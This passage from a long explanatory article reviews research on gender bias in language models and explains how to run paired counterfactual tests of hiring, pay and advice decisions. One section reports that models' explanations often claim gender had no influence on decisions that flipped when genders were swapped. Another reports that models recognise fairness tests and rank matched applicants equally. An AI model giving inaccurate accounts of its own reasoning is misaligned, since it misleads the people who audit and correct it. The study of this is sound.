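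Neplenbroek and colleagues trained probes on Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 3 12B for gender, age, education and other traits. The best probes reached an F1 of about 70 on two groups of equal size, where guessing would give about 50. English proficiency was the easiest trait to detect. So the activations carry some information about users, but much less than earlier work on synthetic conversations might suggest. In that work, a model wrote the conversations to sound like a particular kind of person.

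Even an accurate probe shows only that the model's activations contain information about the user's gender. The activations represent the user's text, which contains clues to gender, so the probe may be inferring gender from those clues even if the model never does.

*On the Mutual Influence of Gender and Occupation in LLM Representations* (An, Baumler and colleagues, 2025) tests how well internal signs of gender predict a model's behaviour. The researchers took nine pairs of words such as "she" and "he", computed how the model's activations differ within each pair, and found the direction that best summarises those differences. A first name's position along this direction indicates how feminine the model's representation of the name is. In Llama 3.1 8B, the positions of 470 names correlated at 0.65 with the share of women among Americans with each name (1 would be a perfect correlation).

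Mentioning a job shifted these positions. "Jody is a nurse" moved Jody towards the feminine end, and "Jody is a comedian" moved Jody towards the masculine end. In three of the four models, jobs had less effect on names that nearly always belong to one gender, which fits what Kotek and colleagues found in 2023.

An and colleagues then put all 470 names into the same biographies, with the pronouns removed, and asked for each person's occupation. For one biography of a writer of Christian devotionals for sports fans, Llama answered "pastor" when the name was Luis and "journalist" when it was Alejandra. The more feminine the name, the less often Llama correctly identified pastors (correlation −0.55) and the more often it correctly identified dietitians (0.68).

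The internal measure predicted this bias only partly. Across the 28 occupations, its link to the model's answers correlated with the actual bias at 0.61 in Llama and 0.76 in Mistral 7B. For nurses, one of the most stereotyped jobs in the set, Llama's answers had a strong bias of 0.66, but the internal measure showed a link of only 0.12, so a tester who relied on it would have missed the bias. For physicians, the measure indicated a bias that the answers did not show.

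### Gender or topic?

In *Language Models Change Facts Based on the Way You Talk*, Kearney, Binns and Gal (2025) compared models' answers by placing each PRISM conversation before each test question, so that the question looked like the next message from the same person. The questions covered medical advice, law, US government benefits, politically charged facts and starting salaries. The researchers designed them so that the right answer would not depend on who was asking, and a doctor checked the medical ones. A salary question, for instance, gives the job, employer, city, degree and experience.

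Llama 3 70B and Qwen3 32B each received two scores, sensitivity and bias. Sensitivity is the share of questions on which the answers to two groups differ significantly. Bias is a consistent lean across all the questions in a domain. A model that recommends a doctor's visit more often to women with headaches and to men with coughs could have high sensitivity and no bias.

In some domains, the answers to more than half the questions were sensitive to gender. Llama 3 recommended higher salaries to women than to men, although the largest average gap between any two groups was only slightly more than $400. Both models gave women more politically liberal answers, and answers to legal and benefits questions also showed some gender bias.

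Kearney and colleagues call the models "extremely sensitive" to identity, but two of their choices make the models seem more sensitive than a user would notice. They measured the probability of "Yes" rather than the answer itself, so a consistent change from 80% to 82% can count as a difference even though nearly all users would see the same answer. For medicine and law, they kept the questions on which each model was least certain, where a small influence has the most effect. These are reasonable ways to find a small effect, but they don't show how many people would get different advice.

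Neplenbroek and colleagues reused the benchmark and recorded the answers that users would see. They drew 50 questions from each domain, tested Llama 3.1 8B, Gemma 3 12B and Qwen3.6 27B, and added 26,521 conversations from the Community Alignment Dataset. For all three models, the average salaries in their answers differed significantly between genders in PRISM, but only by around $100. The largest significant salary gap between groups, across all the traits examined, was $570.65. On the yes/no questions, the largest gap was about 5 percentage points, or 2.5 questions out of 50.

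Between individual conversations, recommended salaries differed by up to $20,000. That comparison exaggerates the contrast, because averages over many people always vary less than single cases. Neplenbroek and colleagues also made a fairer one, using pairs of users. This is the average difference between the salaries that Gemma recommended to two people:

| | Same topic | Different topics |
|---|---|---|
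| Same group | $1,494 | $1,678 |
| Different groups | $1,508 | $1,681 |

"Group" here covers all the traits studied, not only gender. Belonging to different groups added $3 to $14 to the difference between two people's salaries, while discussing different topics added $173 to $184. But two people from the same group who discussed the same topic still got salaries almost $1,500 apart, so most of the variation came from something other than group or topic. PRISM's 22 topics are broad, which may explain part of the remaining difference.

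In the second dataset, which has much finer topics, a statistical model of the conversations' features accounted for 78% of the variation in Llama's salary advice. Topics were the strongest predictors. Earlier talk of luxury travel raised the recommended salary, while talk of budgets or job hunting lowered it. The dataset's collectors had supplied most of the opening messages, so topic can't simply be a proxy for gender here.

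When people choose their own topics, though, topic can be a proxy for gender. Women in PRISM talked more than men about recipes, travel, holiday celebrations, and gender and LGBTQ+ identity, while men talked more about AI, elections, religion and sports. Conversations about LGBTQ+ identity led to more liberal answers on later political questions, and women received more liberal answers on average. A model could produce this gap without inferring that a user is a woman.

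It is less clear how far topic explains the gender gap. When Neplenbroek and colleagues added topic to their statistical model, the influence of the demographic traits fell by only about 14% on average. That figure may understate topic's role, because other features in the model, such as counts of certain kinds of words, already captured some of the topic. Still, their description of topics as "the primary driver of demographic bias" goes further than this result supports. Topic was the best predictor of differences between conversations, and it explains some of the differences between groups.

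The two papers disagree mainly about how to describe the data. Both found gaps between groups that were statistically significant but small in dollars. Kearney and colleagues attributed the gaps to how people write, but their analysis did not control for what people wrote about. Neither paper rules out that a model infers gender and uses it slightly.

For an individual user, instability is the larger problem. An irrelevant earlier chat about holidays can change the salary recommended for a software engineer by far more than gender does. Unfortunately, people who have just been discussing a job search get lower figures, and they are among the most likely to ask about pay.

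Neplenbroek and colleagues added an instruction to give fair advice that favours no group. The number of significant group differences fell from 13 to 1 for political questions but stayed at 12 for salaries. The salary result is unsurprising if topic causes some of the gap, because the model wasn't told to ignore the earlier conversation.

Their experiment is somewhat artificial. The participants were paid, everyone wrote in English, and the test question was unrelated to the conversation before it. The models that gave the advice were also fairly small, so the dollar figures may not apply to current frontier models.

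### Hedges, tag questions and "we"

Writing style is another possible proxy for gender. Linguists have found that women on average use more hedges ("maybe", "I think"), tag questions ("isn't it?"), expressive adjectives ("lovely") and "we" than men do. In *It's How You Ask*, Van Koevering and Field (2026) tested how models respond to these features. They took 427 real requests (200 for emails, 200 for job applications and 27 for resignation letters) from WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations. GPT-4 rewrote each request in two styles, one more direct and one with more of the features associated with women. For example, the direct version of one request was "Compose an email to schedule a Mid-year review with your team", and the other version was "Let's compose an email together to arrange our mid-year appraisal with our team".

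They sent both versions to GPT-4, Gemma 2 27B, Mistral 7B and a small Llama model. For emails and job applications, the women-associated style generally led to replies with shorter words and easier sentences, although Mistral's job applications hardly differed. GPT-4's replies were also less formal. The abstract adds that replies were shorter, which was true of GPT-4's emails, but no model's job applications differed significantly in word count. Resignation letters showed few differences, as one would expect from only 27 requests. (The main text reports a significant difference in their formality, while the detailed results do not.)

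The differences were small. In a follow-up experiment, emails differed by about a third of a school grade in reading level and job applications by a little under half a grade. It is also debatable whether plainer writing is worse. As a preliminary check, Van Koevering and Field had GPT-4 compare 105 pairs of its own replies and judge which author seemed more competent. It called 67 pairs a tie, and favoured the reply to the direct request in 25 and the other reply in 11.

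The model may simply be mirroring the request, answering a plain one plainly and a formal one formally. Van Koevering and Field argue against this because the complexity of a request explained at most 34% of the variation in the complexity of replies, and usually much less. But style accounts for only a small part of that variation, so a factor that explains 5% of it could still produce the whole effect of style. It would be better to check whether the effect disappears when the request's complexity is held constant. Their second test came closer to this by examining whether hedges, "we" and similar words carried over into the replies, which explained only part of the effect. That test did not include the request's overall formality, so some mirroring remains possible.

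The rewriting is a more serious problem. Human raters gave real requests 4.37 on a five-point realism scale, direct rewrites 4.33 and women-associated rewrites only 3.35. Van Koevering and Field's main text gives one average for all rewrites, 3.84, which hides that nearly all the loss of realism was in the women-associated ones. Email requests in the women-associated style averaged nine hedges, compared with about three in the direct style. Some rewrites also changed the task. A student's "help me write an email to my professor" became a question about how to write one, which invites advice instead of a finished email. Part of the measured effect may therefore be a response to odd or altered requests.

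Van Koevering and Field also added "Sign off as [name]" to each request, using the ten most common American names for each gender. The gender of the name had no significant effect on any measure, while the style effect remained. This is evidence against the idea that the models simplified their replies because they inferred from the hedges that the user was a woman. If that were the reason, a sign-off as Mary should have had some effect too. More likely, the models responded to the style itself. Women who write this way would still get plainer replies, as would men.

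Probes on the small Llama model identified the style of a request with 98.8% accuracy and the gender of the name with 71.7%. Van Koevering and Field averaged the activations over the whole prompt, which easily dilutes a single name but not a style that affects every sentence, so the gap doesn't show that the model gives names less weight. Both signals were strongest in the same layer, and Van Koevering and Field suggest in their abstract that names and style may therefore share a mechanism. However, unrelated signals can also be in the same layer, and in their analysis they describe these two as largely independent. Training a probe on names and then testing it on style would check for a shared mechanism more directly.

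### Why studies disagree about names

Names had a clear effect on An and colleagues' biographies but none on Van Koevering and Field's emails. Two large comparisons of cues help explain the difference.

In *Different Demographic Cues Yield Inconsistent Conclusions About LLM Personalization and Bias* (2026), Tonneau, Sehgal and colleagues sent 14.8 million requests for health, salary and legal advice to three models, including GPT-5.2. They signalled the user's race and gender through a name, an earlier conversation or an explicit label, and also signalled race through dialect. For each cue, they measured how much each answer changed from the answer given without a cue, then correlated these changes across questions.

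The study's main results are for race, and it reports similar ones for gender. The same type of cue changed the answers in almost the same way for Black and white users, with a correlation of 0.98. When different types of cue were used for the same group, the correlation between their effects was 0.66. So adding a name to the prompt changes the answers in largely the same way, whoever's name it is. A tester who compares "the user's name is Emily" with no name will mistake this for an effect of gender. The right comparison is between Emily and a man's name.

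*One Persona, Many Cues, Different Results* (Weeber, Neplenbroek and colleagues, 2026) compared six cues on seven models and found that explicit statements produced larger differences between groups than implicit cues did. In one example, Gemma 3 27B answered "yes" to a health question without information about the user. When the prompt said "I am" followed by a gender, it answered "no" for every gender. With a name, it answered "yes" only for the man's name, and with an earlier conversation it answered "yes" for everyone. A researcher who tested only one of these three cues would have found a gender difference only if that cue was the name.

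| Study | Where the name appeared | Outcome | Effect of the name's gender |
|---|---|---|---|
| An and colleagues | In a biography | The occupation chosen | Clear for many occupations |
| Van Koevering and Field | In a sign-off instruction | Complexity and style of a draft | None found |
| Tonneau and colleagues | In a note about the user | Health, salary and legal advice | Very small |
| Weeber and colleagues | In the instructions or the user's message | Advice and political writing | Generally weaker than an explicit statement |

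The difference in tasks probably explains much of the disagreement. In An and colleagues' experiment, the name belonged to the person the model was classifying, and gender helps predict occupation, since most dietitians are women. A model choosing between "dietitian" and "personal trainer" can improve its average accuracy by using the name, but it will misclassify more male dietitians. Knowing the sender's gender doesn't help a model draft an email in the same way.

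An and colleagues ran about 3.6 million prompts per model and reported correlations, which show how consistently accuracy changes with a name's femininity but not how many answers change. This design can detect effects that a test on a few hundred emails would miss. The outcome also matters, because a reading-level score changes gradually, whereas a predicted occupation is either right or wrong, so a slight influence can change the answer in a close case.

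A null result for names applies only to names and to the task tested. The same model may still respond to "I am a woman" or to an earlier conversation, and deleting names from its input would remove neither.

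## Testing whether the attribution changes a decision

A paired test gives the model the same case twice, once with the person described as a woman and once as a man. If the two decisions differ, the gender cue may be the cause, but so may chance or the model's sensitivity to any change in wording. Most of the effort in a good test goes into separating these causes.

### The procedure

1. Take real cases from the deployer's own work, such as last year's job applications, in the form in which the model would receive them. Close calls should be as common in the sample as in practice, because most of the changes occur there. When Bellibatlu, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Instability Floors*, ran sixteen invented medical cases ten times each, with six decisions per case, 75 of the 96 decisions came out the same every time.
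2. Write three versions of each case: a woman's, a man's, and one with gender unstated. Change nothing else. The unstated version helps to show whether a gap comes from favouring one gender or from marking down the other. Leave out cases where gender is relevant to the right answer.
3. Write further versions that change only irrelevant text, for example by rewording a sentence or changing the pronoun of someone else in the file.
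4. Fix the model version and use the deployed system's settings. Run the versions in random order, so that a change in the service halfway through can't look like an effect of gender.
5. Run identical text again, for both the woman's and the man's version, to measure the noise floor.
6. Compare the decisions case by case, then compare the selection rates.

At default settings, Bellibatlu and colleagues found floors between 2.5% and 23.7% in six models. At temperature 0, the floor disappeared in three of the four models they ran on their own computer, but a model they accessed over the internet still changed 2.3% of its decisions. A deployer whose system samples its answers should also test it with sampling, because a cue that moves a probability from 49% to 51% always flips the decision at temperature 0 but changes the chance of selection by only two percentage points with sampling.

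A paired test can't detect discrimination through a proxy. Both versions of a CV contain the same career break, so a penalty for career breaks affects both equally. To find this kind of discrimination, the deployer also has to compare decisions about real women and real men and check whether differences in qualifications explain any gap.

### A worked example

Suppose a company tests a model on 1,000 CVs, with these results:

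| | Selected as a man | Rejected as a man |
|---|---|---|
| Selected as a woman | 220 | 80 |
| Rejected as a woman | 60 | 640 |

The model selects 300 of the women's versions (30%) and 280 of the men's (28%). The impact ratio is the lower rate divided by the higher one, 28/30, or 0.93. It depends heavily on how common selection is. The same two-point gap between rates of 4% and 2% would give a ratio of 0.5. (A later section covers the ratio's legal use.)

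The ratio also doesn't show how many individual decisions changed. All three of these results have selection rates of 30% and 28%:

| Selected in both | Only as a woman | Only as a man | In neither | Impact ratio | Flip rate | McNemar's test |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 280 | 20 | 0 | 700 | 0.93 | 2% | 20.0 (p < 0.001) |
| 220 | 80 | 60 | 640 | 0.93 | 14% | 2.86 (p ≈ 0.09) |
| 0 | 300 | 280 | 420 | 0.93 | 58% | 0.69 (p ≈ 0.41) |

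In the first row, the model is steady and slightly favours women. In the last row, every applicant it selects would lose the place if their CV showed the other gender.

McNemar's test checks for a consistent direction, using only the cases whose decision changed. If the changes had no direction, each would be equally likely to favour the woman or the man, like a coin toss. For the company's 140 changed cases:

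(80 − 60)² / (80 + 60) = 400/140 ≈ 2.86

Coin tosses would give a split at least this uneven about 9% of the time, above the usual 5% threshold, so the evidence that the model favours women is weak. But the test doesn't show equal treatment either, because the 95% range for the true gap runs from 0.3 points in favour of men to 4.3 points in favour of women.

Pairing makes this range narrower. If the company had compared 1,000 women with 1,000 different men at the same two rates, the range would have run from 2 points in favour of men to 6 in favour of women. Knowledge at Wharton, a business school's magazine, describes a hiring study in which the impact ratio was too imprecise for firm conclusions. The researchers therefore changed only the names and pronouns in application materials, and found small but persistent differences.

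### What the noise floor leaves

When the gender changes, 14% of decisions flip. If identical reruns flip 8%, the gender cue accounts for about 6 points. With one rerun per case, the 95% range for that excess is roughly 3 to 9 points, so chance is unlikely to explain it. The model therefore responds to the change of gender. McNemar's test found no clear direction, possibly because the cue helps women in some cases and men in others.

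Noise also weakens McNemar's test. If 80 of the 140 flips were due to chance, about 40 of those would favour women and 40 would favour men, leaving 40 other flips in favour of women and 20 in favour of men. Those 60 alone would give a statistic of 6.67 (p ≈ 0.01), compared with 2.86 (p ≈ 0.09) for all 140.

The 6 points don't mean that gender affects 6% of applicants. Bellibatlu and colleagues show that, for any one case:

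expected flip rate = average noise floor of the two versions + (difference in selection probability)²

If gender fully determines the outcome for 60 of the 1,000 applicants, the difference in probability for each of them is 1, its square is 1, and together they add 6 percentage points to the flip rate. If instead the chances of 240 applicants differed by 50 points, they would add the same 6 points, since 0.5² is 0.25 and a quarter of 24% is 6%. Only repeated runs of each case can distinguish these possibilities.

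Because the gap in selection rates is squared, small effects barely change the flip rate. A model that raised every woman's chance of selection by two percentage points would create a two-point gap in selection rates but add only 0.04 points to the flip rate. So a flip rate no higher than the noise floor isn't evidence of fairness.

The tester has to rerun both versions to measure the floor. If the model selects a case 50% of the time when it is presented as a man's and 90% of the time when it is presented as a woman's, the expected flip rate between versions is 50%. The floor of the man's version is also 50%, so a tester who reran only that version would find no effect. The floor of the woman's version is 18%. The two floors average 34%, which is 16 points below the flip rate. This gap equals the square of the difference between the selection rates (0.4² = 0.16).

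### Harmless rewording as a second baseline

Paraphrasing a prompt shows how a model reacts to changed wording, which rerunning the identical prompt doesn't. In *Compared to What?*, Yang, Levy and colleagues (2026) swapped the patient's gender in 919 medical exam questions, and DeepSeek-R1 changed 14.9% of its answers. When they paraphrased one sentence instead, it changed 14.1%, a statistically indistinguishable share.

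They then tested two Llama models on 100 clinical cases, making two changes to gender and two to writing style. Of the 24 combinations of model, question and change, 14 had an effect greater than sampling noise, but only 2 of those had a significant effect beyond that of paraphrasing, and neither was a gender change.

The paraphrase has to change about as much text as the gender swap does, because the amount of text changed can affect the flip rate. On one question, the rate rose from 6% to 14% as the share of altered words and word pieces rose from 5% to 60%. *When Names Change Verdicts* (2026) instead used twenty random word substitutions per case as its control. That gives a steadier baseline for each case, but random words can alter the meaning more than a paraphrase does.

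Yang and colleagues' baseline may be too strict, since paraphrasing a medical case can shift its meaning slightly, and 100 cases is a small sample. Even so, if harmless rewording flips 13% of the company's decisions, the 14% that flip when the gender changes mostly reflect general instability. The model would be unreliable for close cases, but removing gender cues would do little to fix that.

Flip rates also miss changes that don't cross the threshold for a decision. When Yang and colleagues asked Qwen3-32B whether a biography described a professor or a nurse, changing the person to a woman lowered the log-odds of "professor" by about 0.5. That would turn an even chance into a 38% chance. But the model was rarely near an even chance, so the swap flipped only 0.7 percentage points more answers than paraphrasing did. If a system produces scores or probabilities, the tester should compare those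 as well as the final decisions.

### How many cases and repeats

Young and Matthews (2026), in *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?*, report the smallest difference that their test would detect 80% of the time at the 5% threshold:

2.80 × s / √n

Here n is the number of cases and s is the standard deviation of the paired differences. In the company's test, each difference is +1, 0 or −1, and s is about 0.37. With 1,000 cases, the smallest gap the test can reliably detect is 3.3 points. Detecting a two-point gap takes about 2,700 cases, and a one-point gap about 11,000.

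A deployer with plenty of past cases should add more cases before repeating runs, because repeats help less. Running each version five times and averaging the results would cut the cases needed from 2,700 to about 1,500, but would raise the number of runs from about 5,500 to 15,000. Measuring the noise floor takes at least two runs of each version, and claims about a single applicant need many more. If the model selected a CV in ten of ten runs as a woman's and five of ten as a man's, chance would still produce a gap that large about 3% of the time, which is too often when testing 1,000 applicants.

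A large number of runs can hide how few cases a study tested. Young and Matthews's first study made 30 or 60 comparisons for each patient group and model, but all of them came from six cases. Even if all six had leaned the same way, the p-value would have been 0.03, which is not significant after correcting for seven comparisons. The study couldn't rule out differences of about 20 percentage points in one outcome, so Young and Matthews added 50 cases in a second study. Bellibatlu and colleagues' estimate of one model's noise floor fell from 13.6% with four cases to 8.7% with sixteen.

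A tester who wants to claim that gender makes no important difference should choose the largest acceptable gap in advance and check that the whole range of plausible values falls within that limit. The company's range ends at 4.3 points, so its test rules out a gap of five points but not one of three.

### Do short tests predict realistic behaviour?

Lum, Anthis and colleagues (2025), in *Bias in Language Models*, found no significant correlation between how well models did on short tests of pronouns or stereotypes and how well they did in realistic tasks. The short tests take much less work than a paired test on real cases, but this result suggests they can't replace it.

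One study used three common measures: how far a model is from an even split between men and women, how far it leans towards men, and how closely it follows the stereotype for each job. It applied them first to short answers, such as the next word in a sentence, and then to bedtime stories, profiles of imaginary users and English exercises, all about people in various jobs.

The 2024 version of *Bias in Language Models* covered seven models, including three sizes of Llama 2. In the short tests, the middle size scored as the least biased on all three measures. On longer texts, it scored as the least biased in only two of nine comparisons (three measures in each of three tasks). Picking a size at random would have identified the least biased one in three of the nine, on average.

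Results also differed between the longer tasks, so a model's results on bedtime stories are weak evidence about its English exercises, and weaker still about its hiring decisions. Seven old models are too few to rule out a moderate correlation, and a character's gender in a story is an attribution, not a decision about a real person. But the 2026 comparison of direct questions with generated media content found a similar mismatch in newer models. A short test can give early warning that a new model version behaves differently from the last, but a good score does not justify skipping the paired test.

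### Gender cues in value conflicts

*Do Gender Cues Affect LLM Value Trade-offs?* (Liu, Yu and Liu, 2026) reports a large paired test on dilemmas with no obvious right answer. In each dilemma, two people propose different decisions, each putting a different value first. For example, a manager might want to stop a project for safety while an employee wants the freedom to finish it.

The benchmark has 3,600 such dilemmas in Chinese, about citizenship, work, family and education. A language model generated the candidates and three graduate students checked them. Every dilemma has five versions: no gender stated, two men, two women, and a man and a woman in either arrangement. The researchers presented the proposals in both orders and ran seven models at temperature 0. These are the flip rates for the average and for two of the models:

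| Change | Average of seven models | Qwen3-Max | Llama 3 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two men become two women | 5.01% | 2.01% | 8.50% |
| Unstated becomes two men | 5.96% | 2.60% | 9.47% |
| Unstated becomes two women | 6.38% | 2.69% | 10.42% |
| Unstated becomes a man and a woman | 7.15% and 7.30% | 3.57% and 4.08% | 10.06% and 11.25% |
| The man and the woman swap roles | 8.12% | 5.60% | 9.86% |

On average, swapping the roles of a man and a woman changed more decisions than stating gender when it had been unstated. This was true of GPT-4o-mini and the three Qwen models, but in GLM-4 9B and the two Llama models, at least one of the changes from unstated to stated gender changed more decisions than the swap did.

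Liu, Yu and Liu repeated the runs for only one model, Qwen2.5-7B, whose answers hardly changed. Some flips in the other models may therefore be noise. The study also had no paraphrase baseline. The direction of the flips is stronger evidence, because noise would favour men and women equally. When the swap changed the decision, the models supported the woman's proposal between 69% (Llama 3.1 8B) and 99% (Qwen3-14B) of the time. Most decisions didn't change, so the woman's proposal won only 51.8 to 54.6% of the time across all mixed dilemmas.

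None of the seven models is a current frontier model, and the dilemmas are more evenly balanced than most real cases. The results show that small models and one larger model can favour a proposal because a woman makes it, but the flip rates don't apply to a hiring or medical system.

### What a model's explanation is worth

In the same test, each model had to give a reason for its decision and label gender's influence on it as direct, indirect, absent or impossible to determine. For every decision that changed when the man and woman swapped roles, GPT-4o-mini and Qwen3-Max reported no influence in at least one of the two versions. The other two Qwen models did so for 97 to 98% of their changed decisions, and GLM-4 9B for 77%. In most of the reasons that the researchers sampled, the models cited the merits of the decision or general principles.

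The two Llama models reported no influence in only 5 to 7% of cases and usually chose "indirect influence". This doesn't show that they had more insight, because a model that gave this label to every decision would score just as well.

A model is given only one version of the case, so its explanation can offer a plausible account of that decision but can't report what it would have decided with the genders swapped. Asking for an explanation may also change the decision. When Liu, Yu and Liu asked Qwen3-Max for the decision alone, the flip rate for role swaps rose from 5.6% to 7.4%. A tester should ask for an explanation only if the deployed system does.

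A model's explanations are still worth reading, because one that mentions likely maternity leave immediately reveals a problem. But an explanation that doesn't mention gender is no evidence that gender didn't affect the decision. Kotek and colleagues reached much the same conclusion about pronouns in 2023. A deployer therefore can't replace the paired test with a review of the model's explanations.

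### Common errors

A flip rate is hard to interpret if the report doesn't also say how often decisions flip when the same prompt is rerun. In a small pilot by Bellibatlu and colleagues, changing the patient to a Black woman on Medicaid flipped 6 of 24 decisions, but rerunning identical text flipped 5. *Direction-Flipped Influence Audits Reveal Hidden Structure in Moral Choices of LLMs* (2026) also reran unchanged prompts and found that average choice rates moved by about 1 to 2.5 points, depending on the benchmark.

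If a report gives only averages, such as selection rates or an impact ratio, readers can't tell a model whose decisions rarely change from one that reverses most of them. They also need the number of cases that changed in each direction.

Changing a name can change more than gender. Replacing Greg with Lakisha also changes the apparent ethnicity, and *AgentFairBench* (2026) warns that names signal social class too. One sign of this error is that results differ as much between two women's names as between women's and men's names. The tester should use several names per gender, matched for ethnicity and class, and add a version that states gender outright. Relying on any single cue is risky because, as Tonneau and colleagues found, the gender gap under one type of cue differed in direction from the gap under the majority of cues in 22.6% of comparisons.

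**Fixed order.** If a test always lists the candidates in the same order, an advantage for whoever comes first can look like an advantage for one gender, as with the order of "she" and "he" in pronoun tests. Testers can detect this by reversing the list and checking whether the preference stays with the first position. Vohra and Ravikiran (2026), in *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, tested five recent models and found that first-listed candidates gained 0.11 places in a ranking of four, which was at least comparable to any demographic effect they measured. Order affects some models far more. Mozo Quesada, Gálvez Rojas and López Valverde (2026), in *Swap, Replicate, Read the Mass*, found that swapping two answer options changed between 0% and 72.6% of choices, depending on the model.

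Testers who give different groups different cases can mistake a difference between the cases for a difference between the groups, as Vohra and Ravikiran nearly did. New wording seemed to lower the ratings of applicants with Black names by 0.32 points, but those names had been on different applications. On the same applications, the difference was 0.01. If a gap disappears when the tester compares matching cases, the differences between the cases caused it.

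Even if the model treats everyone alike, the gap between the highest and lowest of eight groups will usually exceed the gap between two reruns. A fair comparison needs as many reruns as groups.

**Models can recognise some tests of fairness.** Vohra and Ravikiran showed models four applications that were identical except for the names, and the models ranked them equal every time. The models also ranked applications equal when only a hobby differed, so the ties don't show fairness. When asked what such a request was for, the models called it a test of fairness or bias 89% of the time. Mixing applications of different quality made the test much harder to recognise.

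A tester can check a whole procedure by adding a known bias to the results and seeing whether the analysis finds it. Vohra and Ravikiran's analysis measured an added gap of 0.50 as 0.48, but couldn't reliably distinguish a gap of 0.10 from zero. Anyone who reports that a test found no bias should also report the smallest bias it could have found.

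## Hiring and pay

Language models can treat women and men differently at several steps of recruitment. An applicant may ask one which jobs to apply for, have it write the CV, and later ask it what salary to request. An employer may use another to score the CV, rank it against others and propose an offer. Most of these steps work from text that an earlier step produced. If a model writes a weaker CV for a woman, a second model that scores every CV fairly will still give her a lower score. Testing the second model on pairs of CVs that differ only in the gender cue would miss this.

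For *Automating inequality?*, a study from Bocconi University in Milan published in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* (PNAS) on 16 November 2026, researchers used language models to write 35,280 CVs, 360 for each of 98 occupations in the American labour market. They varied the applicant's gender and kept the rest of the request the same, then had models score the candidates and suggest salaries. Antipov (2026), in *Топовые нейросети поймали на сексизме и занижении зарплат женщинам в ИТ*, lists the six models: Claude Opus 4.6, GPT 5.4, Grok 4.1, Llama 3.3 70B, DeepSeek 3.2 and Mistral Large 3.

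### Writing the CV

In CVs for women, the models more often stressed friendliness, helpfulness to colleagues and willingness to take on extra duties. Antipov points out that these qualities rarely earn anyone a promotion. The researchers then removed names, pronouns and other direct references to gender, and trained a classifier on the remaining wording. It identified the assigned gender 81% of the time. Guessing would be right 50% of the time if half the CVs were for women.

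The classifier's 81% is far higher than the 58.6% Kimi K2.6 scored on real people's conversations, but the tasks are very different. The classifier read models' descriptions of women and men, so it could pick up the models' own stereotypes. The 81% does mean that deleting the name from a model-written CV leaves plenty of proxies for gender. But Bot Mutiny's *Study Finds Gender Bias in AI Resume Writing and Screening* (2026) rightly warns that it doesn't measure how well an employer could tell a real applicant's gender from a CV.

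Above the Law's *Does AI Give Male Lawyers Better Resumes?* (2026) describes how Jen Horsburgh asked Google's Gemini to tidy up her CV, then tried again under the name Jeff. Gemini called Jennifer's volunteer work "community service" and Jeff's "leadership", and it wrote that Jennifer "assisted with" projects that Jeff "engineered". This is one person's experience, but it matches what the Bocconi team found on a large scale.

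A model can also invent different facts for women and men. In an experiment described by the Stanford Graduate School of Business, ChatGPT gave hypothetical women work histories that made them look younger and less experienced. When asked to rate the CVs, it rated older men highest, even when the women's CVs were based on the same initial information. Experience is a legitimate reason to prefer a candidate, so an auditor who checked only the ratings could easily conclude that they were fair.

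The Bocconi team found smaller differences in content when they gave the models details of the applicant's education and experience. Bot Mutiny attributes this to concrete information leaving the model less room to invent a generic profile. If so, people who paste in a full work history run less risk than people who type only a job title and a name.

### Scoring the CV

A woman's CV may score lower because of the label (the model knows it is a woman's) or because of the wording. To separate the two, a tester can take a CV that a model wrote for a man and one that it wrote for a woman with the same background, and submit each under both labels. With invented scores, the result might be:

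| | Labelled as a man's | Labelled as a woman's |
|---|---|---|
| Written for a man | 80 | 79 |
| Written for a woman | 79 | 78 |

Here the gender label and the wording of the CV each lower the score by one point, so a woman who uses the model's CV and applies as a woman loses two points. The Bocconi team also examined the two causes separately and found that both affected the scores.

Women scored about 2.7% lower than men in occupations where they hold no more than 10% of the jobs, and had an advantage of about the same size where they hold more than 80%. Over all 98 occupations the gap was close to zero. In SMC España's *El uso de la IA en procesos de selección reproduce desigualdades* (2026), a collection of expert reactions, Carlos Carrasco Farré of Toulouse Business School compares the models to a mirror of the labour market, saying they penalise whichever gender is already in the minority.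 He adds that a model could seem fair on average without being fair in any particular occupation. This is slightly overstated, because a bias that favours men at one end of the range and women at the other has to be small somewhere in between. But his main point holds, since an audit that reported only the overall average would have passed these models.

A gap of 2.7% sounds trivial, and for most purposes it would be. It matters in hiring because employers turn scores into decisions with a cutoff. Suppose men's scores average 75 and women's average 73, which is 2.7% lower, and both follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 10. The effect depends on how selective the employer is:

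| Men who pass | Women who pass | Gap in points | Impact ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 42.1% | 7.9 | 0.84 |
| 20% | 14.9% | 5.1 | 0.74 |
| 5% | 3.3% | 1.7 | 0.65 |

As the cutoff rises, the gap in percentage points shrinks but the ratio gets worse. A report that gives only one of these measures can make the same bias look mild or severe.

In the Bocconi team's simulation, women in occupations where women make up less than 10% of workers passed the first screening 4.8 percentage points less often than men. Both Antipov and Carrasco Farré give this figure. This gap would mean an impact ratio of 0.90 if half the men pass, and 0.52 if a tenth do.

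Carrasco Farré recommends auditing each occupation separately, as does Antipov's account of the paper. That is sensible but takes a lot of data. If the differences vary as much as in the worked example of a company testing 1,000 CVs, a paired test needs about 470 cases to detect a 4.8-point gap reliably. A company that recruits for twenty jobs would need more than 9,000 past applications in total to test every job. Grouping the jobs by their share of women, as the Bocconi team did, takes far fewer applications and keeps the opposite biases from cancelling out.

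### Suggesting a salary

When the researchers stated the applicant's gender, the models suggested salaries for women that were on average 1.6% lower than for comparable men, or about $79 less on a monthly salary of $5,000. Unlike the bias in scores, the pay bias did not average out across occupations. In occupations where the actual pay gap between women and men is especially large, the difference could reach about $186, or 3.7%. Carrasco Farré notes that the bias is still far smaller than the actual pay gap.

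The researchers also signalled gender with a name instead of stating it directly. In occupations with a large pay gap, five of the six models still suggested lower pay for women, while GPT 5.4 suggested higher pay for women. Weeber and colleagues also found that results depended on the type of cue.

The pay results deserve a little more caution than the rest. The project's registration, *Generative AI and Labor Market Discrimination* (Elass, 2024), lists two main outcomes: gender differences in the CVs that models write and in the rates at which CVs pass screening. Registering outcomes in advance prevents researchers from measuring many things and reporting only the striking ones. Pay is not on the public list, although it may be in the part of the plan that is not public. The registration dates from May 2024, before any of the six models came out, and planned 45,000 CVs rather than 35,280.

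An earlier abstract of the project, which Elass wrote with Germain Gauthier, Debora Nozza and Paola Profeta, reported that models discriminated against women, and more so when they both wrote and screened the CVs. The main result of the published study was that the scores showed almost no average gap. Newer models or a different set of occupations could explain the change. Whatever the reason, the average is unstable, and the pattern across occupations is more informative.

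### What instructions and extra detail changed

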